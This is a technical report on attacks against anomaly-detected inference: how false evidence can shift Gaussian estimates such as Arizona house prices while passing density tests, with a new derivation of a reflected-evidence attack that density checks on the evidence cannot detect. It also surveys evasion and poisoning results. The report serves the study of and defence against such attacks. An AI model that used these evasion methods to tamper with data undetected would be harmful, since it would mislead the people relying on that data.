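# The trade-off between impact and detectability in attacks whose inputs must look probable

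## How a model of normal data raises an alarm, and what avoiding it costs an attacker

An anomaly detector compares new data with a model of normal data and raises an alarm when the new data look too improbable. An attacker who feeds false data to such a detector wants the data to do damage by misleading whoever relies on them, but also to look probable enough to pass. The most damaging alterations are usually also the least probable, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to settle for less damage. How much less depends on the model, the alarm and what the attacker knows.

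One test case in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) uses house prices in Arizona. For January 2000, the property company Zillow had a home value index for only eleven of the state's fifteen counties. An analyst could fit a model to data from later years, when all fifteen counties have figures, and use it to infer the four missing values from the eleven reported ones, perhaps for tax assessment. Someone who can change the eleven reports before they reach the analyst can move the four estimates. The eleven reports are the evidence, meaning the observed values on which the model conditions. Impact is how far the attack moves the inference, and detectability is how strongly the altered reports suggest tampering.

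### The alarm as a limit on distance

A model of normal data gives every input $x$ a density $f(x)$, which is roughly the probability per unit of volume around $x$. The logarithm of the density is the log-likelihood. A density test raises an alarm when $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold flags more unusual inputs but also more genuine ones, so the defender usually chooses $\tau$ to give a tolerable false-alarm rate (the share of genuine inputs that set off the alarm).

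The algebra is cleanest for the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. It has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log f(x) = \log f(\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(x)^2, \qquad d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The quantity $d(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance: distance from the mean in standard deviations, with correlations taken into account. Density depends on $x$ only through $d(x)$, so the condition $f(x) < \tau$ is the same as

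$$d(x)^2 > 2\log\frac{f(\mu)}{\tau}.$$

For a Gaussian, a density threshold is equivalent to a limit on Mahalanobis distance, and the inputs that pass fill an ellipsoid around the mean.

With one variable and a 5% false-alarm rate, the model raises an alarm when a value is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, where the density falls below about 15% of its peak. If county values average \$100,000 with a standard deviation of \$10,000, anything from \$80,400 to \$119,600 passes. An attacker who starts from a genuine value of \$115,000 can raise it by only \$4,600 but can lower it by \$34,600. How far an attacker can move a value without raising an alarm therefore depends on the genuine value and the direction of the change.

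With $k$ variables, the squared distance of genuine data follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which determines the cut-off. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on models of tabular data, sets its outlier threshold this way. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off distance is 2.45 for two variables and 4.44 for eleven. It grows because small deviations add up even in genuine data. If the eleven variables were uncorrelated, an attacker could hold ten at their averages and move the last more than four standard deviations from its own without triggering the joint test. The test also never flags data for being too close to the mean, although genuine data with many variables are seldom that close.

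### Measuring the damage

When the defender's inference is itself a probability distribution, a natural measure of impact is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution the defender should have reached and the one the attack produces. For densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

the average, over data drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It is zero only when the distributions coincide. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the standard closed form for two Gaussians in $n$ dimensions:

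$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|} + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1) - n + (\mu_2-\mu_1)^{T}\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)\right).$$

If the covariances are equal, the logarithm is zero and the trace equals $n$, which cancels the $-n$. This leaves half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5, two gives 2, and three gives 4.5.

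Altering the evidence in a Gaussian model changes the mean of the inferred values but not their covariance, so Caballero and colleagues use the equal-covariance formula to measure impact. They measure plausibility as the log-ratio of the density of the altered evidence to the density at the mode, which is minus half a squared Mahalanobis distance. Impact and plausibility then have the same units.

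The measure expresses a shift in standard deviations of the defender's remaining uncertainty rather than in dollars, so a modest dollar shift produces a large divergence when the model leaves little uncertainty about the hidden values. The divergence also grows with the square of the shift. Two successive one-standard-deviation shifts in the same direction each have a divergence of 0.5, but their combined divergence is 2. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for small divergences, this fourfold increase is the largest possible between Gaussians, even when their covariances differ.

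### Three ways to write the attacker's problem

Write $z$ for the altered evidence, $I(z)$ for its impact and $D(z)$ for its detectability. The attacker can solve any of these:

$$\max_z\; I(z)\ \text{ subject to }\ D(z)\le\delta$$

$$\max_z\; I(z)-\lambda D(z)$$

$$\min_z\; D(z)\ \text{ subject to }\ I(z)\ge r$$

Maximising impact under a limit on detectability suits an attacker who knows the alarm threshold, because if the threshold is sharp, a more unusual input that stays below it is no more likely to raise an alarm. Maximising the weighted difference between impact and detectability suits an attacker who doesn't know the threshold, or who faces a human reviewer whose suspicion grows gradually. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of impact the attacker would give up to reduce detectability by one unit. Minimising detectability suits an attacker with a fixed aim, such as getting one loan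 approved.

All three appear in the literature on classifiers, often with the size of the change in place of $D$. He and colleagues describe attacks that raise a model's error as far as a size limit allows, attacks that find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises a weighted sum. Mixtures are also common. For example, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) sets a hard limit on the distance between the original and altered inputs and adds a weighted density term to the objective.

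Solving any of these problems repeatedly with a different limit, weight or required impact yields a series of attacks. The ones worth having form the Pareto front, the set of attacks whose impact cannot rise unless detectability also rises. Varying the limit can in principle reach every point on the front, but varying the weight may miss some. Suppose the attacker can leave a report at its average, move it by one standard deviation or move it by two. Count detectability in standard deviations and impact by KL divergence, scaled so that the impacts are 0, 1 and 4. All three options lie on the front. If each option's score is its impact minus $\lambda$ times its detectability, the scores are $0$, $1-\lambda$ and $4-2\lambda$. The largest move scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 2, and leaving the report at its average scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 2. No weight selects the middle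 option, but a limit of one standard deviation does.

No weighting selects the middle option, because it lies below the straight line between its neighbours. A front with such a dent counts as non-convex here. Whether the dent appears depends partly on how detectability is measured. With squared distance, the same three attacks are still on the front but lie on a straight line. Caballero and colleagues trace their fronts with weights from 0.01 to 0.99, after scaling each objective by its best attainable value. They call the curves approximate because their solver could not guarantee the best attack at each weight. The curves would also miss any attacks that lie in a dent.

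### Why a small change can look odd and a large one normal

Limits on the size of a change exclude different attacks from limits on plausibility. Many studies use only the first kind, but Caballero and colleagues use both. Besides the density term, they let no county's figure move by more than \$15,000 and, in a loan example, no entry by more than 10%.

Suppose the prices in two neighbouring counties have a correlation of 0.95 and both start at their average. Raising both by two standard deviations gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.03, which is below the two-variable cut-off of 2.45 and raises no alarm. Raising one by half a standard deviation and lowering the other by half gives a distance of 3.16, which does raise the alarm. The first change is four times as large but goes undetected because it follows the correlation between the two prices, which the second change breaks.

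Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, illustrate this with credit applications, where an applicant's age and number of dependants are correlated. They replace the plain size limit with a limit $\epsilon$ on the Mahalanobis length of the change, and for Gaussian data they relate that limit to a density threshold. But the limit controls the final density only in combination with the starting point, because a record that starts $d$ standard deviations from the mean can end up as far out as $d+\epsilon$.

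*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested two standard attacks on six datasets under the same size limit. An alarm based on Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the altered electricity-market records but all of the altered phishing records, so the size of a change was a poor predictor of whether it would be detected.

### What plausibility costs in practice

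In the same study, He and colleagues built a more plausible attack that was flagged less often than a standard one but also succeeded less often. It searches within the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, so altered records tend to keep the correlations of genuine ones. The target was a neural network that predicts income from census data. The standard attack fooled it on 95.8% of records, and the alarm flagged 78.2%. The plausible attack fooled it on 51.0%, and the alarm flagged 16.5%.

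So requiring plausibility cut the attacker's successes by nearly half. The plausible attack still did better once detection was counted. Multiplying the success rate by the unflagged share, as the paper does, gives 42.6% for the plausible attack and 20.8% for the standard one, though this treats success and detection as independent, which they may not be. On the phishing data, the plausible attack succeeded 98.0% of the time, against 94.6% for the standard one. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, it succeeded only 9.4% of the time, against 98.7%, because there were too few records to train a good autoencoder. The loss in success therefore depends partly on the quality of the attacker's own model of normal data. The flagged shares are safer as comparisons than as absolute rates, because the paper's formula compares the plain distance, not its square, with the chi-squared value. If the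 formula is read literally, the alarm is much laxer than the intended 5%.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies attacks on models that predict future video frames and then act on the prediction. The attack stayed within its size limit, and checks on the magnitude of the data detected it no better than chance. A test of whether the predicted frames were consistent with the model's own learned patterns separated clean from corrupted cases perfectly at the two larger attack sizes, and fairly well at the smallest. In a further experiment, an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack with the detector in mind, added the detector's score to the attack's objective as a penalty. This attack evaded the detector, but only by no longer corrupting the prediction.

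*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that its attack could avoid detection with almost no loss of success. The attack changes an image by at least a set amount while the classifier keeps the original label. When the attacker ignored detection, a Mahalanobis distance test on the classifier's internal features caught every such image. Adding a tiny penalty on that distance to the attack cut detection to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

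The gap most likely comes from what each test measures. A trade-off exists only where damage and suspicion depend on the same thing. In the video case, much of the damage consists of departures from the model's learned patterns, so an attacker cannot remove those departures and keep the damage. In the image case, the attacker wants the label to stay the same, and moving the internal features back towards those of ordinary images helps keep it the same.

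### Where the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

In all these cases the attacker alters the data that a trained model receives. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. The impact is then the error of the model that the defender later trains, so to evaluate a possible attack, the attacker has to work out what model it would produce. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) found a clear trade-off for every pairing of dataset and outlier detector it tried, with stronger attack points doing more harm but also getting higher outlier scores. A point does no harm if the defender finds and deletes it. A density test can detect only points that are improbable under the distribution of the data, but according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), poisoned points can also be detected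 if they have an unusual effect on the trained model.

A white-box attacker knows the defender's model fully, and a grey-box attacker knows it only in part. In the house-price case, the white-box attacker knows the exact mean and covariance, while the grey-box attacker has a probability distribution over their possible values. Caballero and colleagues have the grey-box attacker maximise the expected value of the weighted objective.

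Making inputs look plausible can help a grey-box attacker. Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot see the target classifier and trains a substitute on similar data. The substitute is unreliable where data are sparse, so an input that fools it there may fail against the real classifier. Their density term steers the attack towards regions with many legitimate examples, where the substitute is more reliable, but the attacker may have to make more changes to reach the same score.

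A defender also gains little by keeping only the detector's parameters secret, at least in the image experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. A second detector, fitted to separate data, missed the altered images just as the original did. The attacker only needed to know what kind of test the defender was using.

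## The best attack on inference from a multivariate Gaussian

For a Gaussian model, the trade-off between impact and detectability has an exact form. Caballero and colleagues (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) consider a defender who infers hidden variables $Y$ from evidence $Z$. A white-box attacker intercepts the true evidence $z'$ and passes on false evidence $z$ instead. Impact and detectability are both quadratic functions of $z$, so the best attack is easy to compute in some cases, and the simplest cases take only a few lines of algebra.

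### What false evidence does to the inference

The defender's model gives $Y$ and $Z$ the means $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$. Its covariance matrix has a block $\Sigma_{YY}$ for the hidden variables, a block $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ for the evidence and a block $\Sigma_{YZ}$ (transposed, $\Sigma_{ZY}$) for the covariances between the two. After seeing $z$, the defender has a Gaussian distribution for $Y$ with mean $m(z)$ and covariance $S$:

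$$m(z)=\mu_Y+B(z-\mu_Z),\qquad S=\Sigma_{YY}-B\,\Sigma_{ZY},\qquad B=\Sigma_{YZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the coefficients of a regression of $Y$ on $Z$. The evidence $z$ appears in the mean but not in $S$, because in a Gaussian model a measurement removes the same amount of uncertainty whatever its value. The attacker can therefore shift the defender's estimates but cannot make the defender less sure of them.

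The KL divergence is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means, which differ by $B(z-z')$, so the impact is

$$I(z)=\tfrac12\,(z-z')^{T}Q\,(z-z'),\qquad Q=B^{T}S^{-1}B.$$

Caballero and colleagues write $Q$ in terms of the inverse of the full covariance matrix, which gives the same result. They prove that $Q$ is positive semidefinite, so no change to the evidence has negative impact, though some changes may have none. Changes with no impact always exist when there are more evidence variables than hidden ones. For example, eleven reported house prices can vary in at least seven independent directions without changing the estimates for four unreported counties.

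All this assumes that the defender treats the model's parameters as known. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study defenders who keep a probability distribution over the parameters. In their linear regression, the variance of a prediction grows as the input moves away from the training data, so an attacker who moves the input can also change the defender's confidence. In one attack, they tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction but fell short, because the input lay among the training data and would have had to move well outside them.

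Detectability is Caballero and colleagues' measure of plausibility with its sign reversed:

$$D(z)=\log\frac{f(\mu_Z)}{f(z)}=\tfrac12\,(z-\mu_Z)^{T}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-\mu_Z).$$

Impact grows with distance from the true evidence, and detectability with distance from the mean.

Take the smallest possible case, in which $Y$ and $Z$ are single standard normal variables with correlation 0.9. The defender's estimate of $Y$ is $0.9z$, with a variance of $1-0.81=0.19$, so

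$$I(z)=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.81}{0.19}\,(z-z')^2,\qquad D(z)=\tfrac12 z^2.$$

Suppose the true evidence is 0 and the attacker reports 2. The log-density of the report is 2 below the maximum, so its density is 13.5% of the peak. The report moves the estimate of $Y$ from 0 to 1.8. This is an error of more than four standard deviations, because the defender's remaining standard deviation is only 0.44, and the KL divergence is 8.5. The defender's 95% interval for $Y$ now runs from about 0.95 to 2.65 and contains the true value only about 1.5% of the time. Yet the report is barely suspicious, since a density test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags it but one with a 4% rate does not.

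The impact-to-detectability ratio of this attack is $0.81/0.19$, or 4.26. A larger or smaller move from 0 has the same ratio, because impact and detectability both grow with the square of the distance.

### Weighing impact against plausibility

The attacker in the paper maximises a weighted sum of impact and plausibility, $I(z)-\lambda D(z)$, in which $\lambda$ is the price on detectability. Impact is a convex function of $z$ (it curves upwards, like a bowl), while plausibility is concave (it curves downwards, like a hill). In the two-variable case the sum is

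$$I(z)-\lambda D(z)=\tfrac12(4.26-\lambda)\,z^2-4.26\,z'z+\text{constant}.$$

If $\lambda$ is above 4.26, the sum has a single maximum, and the attacker only has to find it. If $\lambda$ is below 4.26, the sum rises without limit as $z$ becomes more extreme, because each further step adds more in impact than it loses in plausibility. A best attack then exists only if $z$ is bounded in some other way. Caballero and colleagues therefore require $z$ to lie in a bounded feasible region, which represents the defender's other safeguards and the attacker's own limits. In the house-price case, this region is the box formed by the \$15,000 limits.

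The convexity arises because the attacker does not care in which direction the estimates move. If the attacker wanted only to push one estimate upwards, the impact would be linear in $z$, and impact minus the penalty would have a single peak for any positive weight on detectability.

The paper sets the trade-off through two raw weights, $u_1$ for impact and $u_2=1-u_1$ for plausibility. To put the objectives on a similar scale, it divides each weight by the magnitude of the best value its objective can reach in the feasible region, $|\phi_1^*|$ or $|\phi_2^*|$. This is a second reason to bound the region, because impact alone has no maximum without a bound. The scaling is flawed because the paper drops constant terms from both objectives before computing these best values, which makes them depend on where the zero of the measurement scale lies. If the evidence is first centered by subtracting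 its mean, and the feasible region includes the mean, the best plausibility value is zero and the division fails. A raw weight of one half therefore does not represent the same trade-off in two different datasets.

### The eigenvalue bounds

With several evidence variables, the weighted sum may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Write $w_1=u_1/|\phi_1^*|$ and $w_2=u_2/|\phi_2^*|$ for the scaled weights, so that $\lambda=w_2/w_1$. The eigenvalues of the matrix $w_1Q-w_2\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}$ measure the sum's curvature along the matrix's principal directions. The sum is concave if no eigenvalue is positive, convex if none is negative, and a saddle otherwise.

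Caballero and colleagues bound these eigenvalues with Weyl's inequalities, which limit the eigenvalues of a sum of matrices in terms of those of its parts. Their conditions run over many pairs of eigenvalues, but one pair in each is the most demanding and decides the matter. Let $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $Q$, and $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ those of $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}$. The sum is certain to be concave if $w_1q_{\max}\le w_2p_{\min}$, and certain to be convex if $w_1q_{\min}\ge w_2p_{\max}$. In terms of the raw weight on impact, the two limits are

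$$u_1^-=\frac{p_{\min}/|\phi_2^*|}{q_{\max}/|\phi_1^*|+p_{\min}/|\phi_2^*|},\qquad u_1^+=\frac{p_{\max}/|\phi_2^*|}{q_{\min}/|\phi_1^*|+p_{\max}/|\phi_2^*|}.$$

The attacker's problem is concave and easy to solve at or below $u_1^-$, and convex at or above $u_1^+$. The bounds do not determine whether it is concave or convex between these two values.

The paper tested how conservative the bounds are by generating 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several settings and finding the true changeover points by brute force. The interval between the bounds was wider than the true saddle interval, by a median of less than 0.15 in every setting on a scale from 0 to 1. This excess tended to be smaller for larger matrices.

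On real data, the bounds can be almost uninformative. In the house-price case, $u_1^-$ is 0.000037 and $u_1^+$ is 1. With eleven reports and only four hidden prices, some changes to the evidence have no impact, so $q_{\min}$ is zero and $u_1^+$ must equal 1.

The lower bound can be far too strict because it compares the direction of greatest impact with the direction in which the penalty for implausibility is smallest, and the two may differ. Suppose two unrelated evidence variables each predict their own hidden variable with correlation 0.9, and one has a standard deviation of 1 while the other has 10. Each pair behaves like the two-variable example, so the sum becomes concave once $\lambda$ reaches 4.26, but the Weyl bound guarantees concavity only once $\lambda$ reaches 426. Measuring the second variable in units ten times as large would remove the discrepancy without changing the attack.

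### The exact ratio

An exact condition must not depend on the choice of units. This report derives one below from the formulas in Caballero and colleagues' paper, using canonical correlations. The derivation and the results on reflected evidence that follow from it are not in that paper.

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlations in 1936 to measure what schoolchildren's reading scores had in common with their arithmetic scores. Take one weighted sum of the variables in $Y$ and another of the variables in $Z$, and choose the weights to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The second, $\rho_2$, is the strongest correlation available from sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe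 a convenient way to compute them. It begins by whitening each set of variables, which means changing coordinates so that every direction has a standard deviation of 1 and nothing within the set is correlated. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of the matrix of covariances between the two whitened sets,

$$M=\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{YZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1/2}.$$

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. The number of non-zero singular values is at most the number of variables in the smaller set.

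Now whiten the evidence by setting $\tilde z=\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1/2}(z-\mu_Z)$. Detectability becomes $\tfrac12\|\tilde z\|^2$, half the ordinary squared length of $\tilde z$. The impact matrix becomes $K=\Sigma_{ZZ}^{1/2}Q\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{1/2}$. From the definitions of $B$ and $S$,

$$B\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{1/2}=\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}M,\qquad S=\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}\,(\mathbf 1-MM^{T})\,\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix. Substituting both into $K$ cancels every factor of $\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}$ and leaves

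$$K=M^{T}(\mathbf 1-MM^{T})^{-1}M.$$

Along the $i$-th principal direction, $M$ stretches by $\rho_i$, so $K$ has the eigenvalue

$$r_i=\frac{\rho_i^2}{1-\rho_i^2}.$$

Any remaining eigenvalues are zero.

If the true evidence is at the mean, an attack's impact-to-detectability ratio, the KL divergence it gains per unit of log-density, is $\tilde z^{T}K\tilde z/\|\tilde z\|^2$. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue, $r_1$, which the attacker reaches by moving along the first canonical direction. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but inverted measure, the detector evidence that an attack must reveal per unit of harm.

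The same number determines when the attacker's problem is easy. In whitened coordinates, the curvature of the weighted sum along direction $i$ is $r_i-\lambda$. The sum is therefore concave exactly when $\lambda\ge r_1$, wherever the true evidence lies. In the paper's raw weights the condition is

$$u_1\le\frac{|\phi_1^*|}{|\phi_1^*|+r_1|\phi_2^*|}.$$

When the true evidence is at the mean, $r_1$ is also the threshold for attacking. Above $r_1$, the attacker does best to leave the evidence unchanged, and below it, to move the evidence as far as the feasible region allows.

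With a single hidden variable $Y$, $\rho_1^2$ is the $R^2$ of the regression of $Y$ on the evidence, the share of the variance of $Y$ that the evidence explains. The best attack moves each evidence variable in proportion to its covariance with $Y$, so it can move variables to which the regression gives no weight. Suppose $Y$ has correlation 0.9 with $Z_1$, and $Z_2$ has correlation 0.95 with $Z_1$ but adds nothing to the prediction. Moving only $Z_1$ from 0 to 2 has an impact of 8.5 but lowers the log-density by 20.5, because such different values are improbable for two variables this strongly correlated. Also moving $Z_2$ to 1.9 leaves the impact unchanged and reduces the drop to 2. A defender who looked for tampering only with the influential variables would miss the change to $Z_2$.

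### Why informative evidence is cheap to attack

The ratio $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$ is the variance the evidence explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained, and it rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1. The table assumes one hidden variable and one evidence variable, both standard normal, with the true evidence at the mean.

| Correlation | Impact-to-detectability ratio | Distance the evidence must move to put the estimate off by two remaining standard deviations | Change in the estimate when the evidence moves from 0 to 2 |
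|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 6.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 4.26 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 49.3 | 0.28 | 1.98 |

To shift the defender's estimate by two posterior standard deviations, an attacker must report a value that a density test would almost certainly flag if the correlation is 0.5, but can report an ordinary value if it is 0.99. Stronger correlation makes the estimate follow the reported value more closely and also shrinks the posterior standard deviation, so a smaller change in the report is enough.

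In information theory, the attacker's ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio of the evidence. According to *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025), a direction with signal-to-noise ratio $r$ adds $\tfrac12\log(1+r)$ to the mutual information, the amount that one set of variables reveals about another. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives the total for Gaussian variables as $-\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1-\rho_i^2)$. The two agree if $r_i=\rho_i^2/(1-\rho_i^2)$, which is the attacker's ratio. Each extra half bit of information from the evidence along a direction doubles $1+r$.

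How the information is spread also matters, because the attacker can concentrate on the best direction. A single pair with correlation 0.9 carries about 1.2 bits and has a ratio of 4.26. If the same 1.2 bits are split equally among four independent pairs, each pair has a correlation of about 0.58, and the best ratio is only 0.51. So evidence with more total information does not always give the attacker a higher ratio.

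The effect looks strong largely because KL divergence is the measure of damage. The last column of the table shows the change in the estimate in standard deviations of $Y$ itself, which levels off just below 2. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ratio more than eleven times as large but moves the estimate only 10% further. KL divergence is a reasonable measure when the defender acts on stated confidence, for example by not checking estimates with narrow intervals. For a defender whose loss depends on the error in dollars, a higher correlation makes the attack only slightly more harmful, and it improves every estimate made without an attack.

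### Reflected evidence

When the true evidence is away from the mean, some attacks don't lower its density. In the two-variable example, suppose the true evidence is 1 and the attacker reports −1. The two values are equally far from the mean, so they have the same density. The estimate of $Y$ moves from 0.9 to −0.9, a shift of 1.8 and a KL divergence of 8.5. Moving the evidence from the mean, 0, to 2 produced the same shift and divergence but lowered the log-density by 2.

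The attack works with any number of variables. Reflecting all the evidence through the mean, from $z'$ to $2\mu_Z-z'$, never changes its density. If successive reports are independent and the genuine evidence follows the defender's model, a series of reflected reports has exactly the same distribution as a series of genuine ones, so no test on the evidence alone can tell them apart, however many reports it collects. The average impact over all genuine values is 8.5 in the two-variable case and twice the sum of the ratios $r_i$ with more variables.

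Reflection is also the best attack at one particular price. In two variables, when $\lambda$ is above $r$, the top of the hill is at

$$z^*=-\frac{r}{\lambda-r}\,z'.$$

The minus sign means that the best false report is on the opposite side of the mean from the truth. At $\lambda=2r$, or 8.5 in the example, it is the exact reflection of the truth. With a detectability penalty of $\lambda=10$, an attacker facing true evidence of 1 reports −0.74, which is more probable than the truth. With $\lambda=6$, the attacker reports −2.45. A high penalty therefore pulls the false report towards the mean, where the density is highest, but doesn't stop the attack, because moving a genuine value to the mean already does some damage.

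A defender with a fixed cut-off has the same problem. Under the 5% test's cut-off of 1.96, an attacker can achieve a KL divergence of at most 8.2 when the true value is 0. When the true value is 1, the attacker can lower it to −1.96 and achieve 18.7.

Reflection requires large changes, so a limit on how far each value may move can prevent it. The attacker must also control all the correlated evidence. Suppose two readings have a correlation of 0.95, both equal 1, and the attacker can change only the first. Reporting −1 for the first then gives a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3, above the two-variable cut-off of 2.45.

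The deception also fails if the defender later learns $Y$. Suppose the true evidence was 1 and $Y$ turns out to be 0.9, as that evidence predicted. Together, the reported −1 and the observed 0.9 lie at a distance of 4.2 and fail the joint test. More generally, when the hidden variables take the values that the true evidence predicted, the false report raises the joint detectability by its impact plus any change in the detectability of the evidence. A reflected attack leaves the detectability of the evidence unchanged, so one with an impact of 8.5 lowers the joint log-density by 8.5, which the defender can discover by checking some estimates against the outcome.

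### When the best attack is hard to find

If the sum is concave and the feasible region is convex, any local maximum is also a global maximum, and Caballero and colleagues note that standard methods find the best attack easily. If the sum is not concave, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of variables. When the sum is convex, the best attack lies at a corner of the region. A box around eleven reports has 2,048 corners, but one around fifty has more than a million billion. When the sum is saddle-shaped, the best attack may lie on a face of the box rather than at a corner, so checking the corners isn't enough. The paper points to specialised methods for these cases, such as replacing the problem with an easier one whose solution bounds the true optimum. If the region is not convex, the attacker must use a global solver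 or search from many starting points and accept the best result found.

The difficulty of finding the best attack depends partly on the shape of the feasible region. *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) explains that optimising any quadratic function over a single ball is easy, even when the function is not concave, but that adding an arbitrary set of linear constraints makes the problem NP-hard. *Weakly polynomial efficient minimization of a non-convex quadratic function with logarithmic barriers* (2018) notes that a box constraint alone makes the problem NP-hard in general. A density test on Gaussian evidence allows everything within an ellipsoid, which whitening turns into a ball. Maximising impact is therefore easy for an attacker whose only constraint is passing the test.

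In that case the Pareto front is also concave, meaning each extra unit of detectability adds no more impact than the last. Every attack on the front is therefore optimal for some weight $\lambda\ge r_1$ on detectability, and varying $\lambda$ finds them all. The front may not be concave when the attacker must also keep each variable within its own limits.

Bienstock's main result is a polynomial-time method for solving problems with a fixed number of quadratic limits, to any chosen accuracy, as long as one of the limits is an ellipsoid. A defender might combine a density test with the limit that Erdemir and colleagues proposed on the Mahalanobis length of the change. The attacker would then have to stay inside two ellipsoids, one around the mean and one around the true evidence. This would rule out many large reflections, but by Bienstock's result it would not make the best remaining attack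 hard to compute. Separate limits on each variable can make the problem NP-hard in theory, but NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and is weak protection for a small model. For the eleven house prices, a commercial solver found a damaging attack in less than a second.

### Other measures and limits

Caballero and colleagues present KL divergence and the log-density penalty as one choice among many. An attacker could instead measure impact with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because false evidence leaves the covariance unchanged, both measures depend only on how many remaining standard deviations the mean shifts, and both increase with that shift. The same attack therefore maximises both under a fixed limit on detectability. The best attacks differ once the attacker weighs impact against plausibility, because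 total variation cannot exceed 1. Moving the evidence from 0 to 2 gives a total variation of 0.96 when the correlation is 0.9 and almost exactly 1 when it is 0.99, while the KL divergence rises from 8.5 to 98.5. With total variation, a larger shift eventually adds too little impact to justify the loss of plausibility. However, the objective is no longer quadratic, so the convexity conditions and solvers for quadratic problems no longer apply.

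Squared error in the original units would keep the problem quadratic. It would suit an attacker who wants to change tax bills, but it does not depend on how confident the defender is. For two standard normal variables, the best ratio would be $\rho^2$ instead of $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, so it could never exceed 1.

The paper also considers replacing the plausibility penalty with a second KL divergence, between the inference from average evidence and the inference from $z$. This simplifies the algebra, because the curvature becomes $(w_1-w_2)Q$ and the sum is concave whenever $w_1\le w_2$. But as Caballero and colleagues point out, this penalty doesn't account for associations within the evidence. In the example where $Z_2$ tracks $Z_1$, the penalty is no higher for a report of 2 and 0 than for one of 2 and 1.9, although the first is about a hundred million times less probable. When the true evidence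 is at the mean, the penalty equals the impact, so there is no trade-off between them.

The simplest alternative drops the penalty and requires only that $z$ stay within some distance of $z'$. Arce and colleagues use such a limit to represent the attacker's need to avoid detection. In one of their experiments, a winery misreports a wine's measurements to a rating agency, and the agency's probability that the quality score exceeds 7.5 rises from almost zero to more than 0.9. The limit ignores how common the false combination of measurements is, and it doesn't let the attacker give up a little impact for a little more plausibility. Suppose there are two standard normal variables, the true evidence is 1, and the attacker can change it by at most 1. Reports of 0 and 2 then have the same impact and are equally acceptable, although 0 is the most probable value and 2 has less than a seventh of its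 density.

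## House prices, a loan and a moving object: the Gaussian attack in tests

Caballero and colleagues tried their attack on three Gaussian models: one of Arizona house prices, a regression that predicts the interest rate on a loan, and a tracker for a moving object. The damage, measured by KL divergence, reached 255 for the house prices but only 0.007 for the loan, mostly because the evidence predicts the hidden values far better for the house prices.

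### Four inferred house prices

The defender fits the house-price model to monthly values from May 2016 to February 2023. Four counties (Yuma, Cochise, Apache and La Paz) have no report for January 2000. With equal raw weights on impact and plausibility, the best attack the solver found changes eight of the eleven reports by the maximum \$15,000. It raises Maricopa, Yavapai, Coconino, Navajo and Gila by that amount and lowers Pima, Pinal and Graham by the same. It also raises Santa Cruz by \$12,800 and lowers Mohave by \$7,900 and Greenlee by \$2,400.

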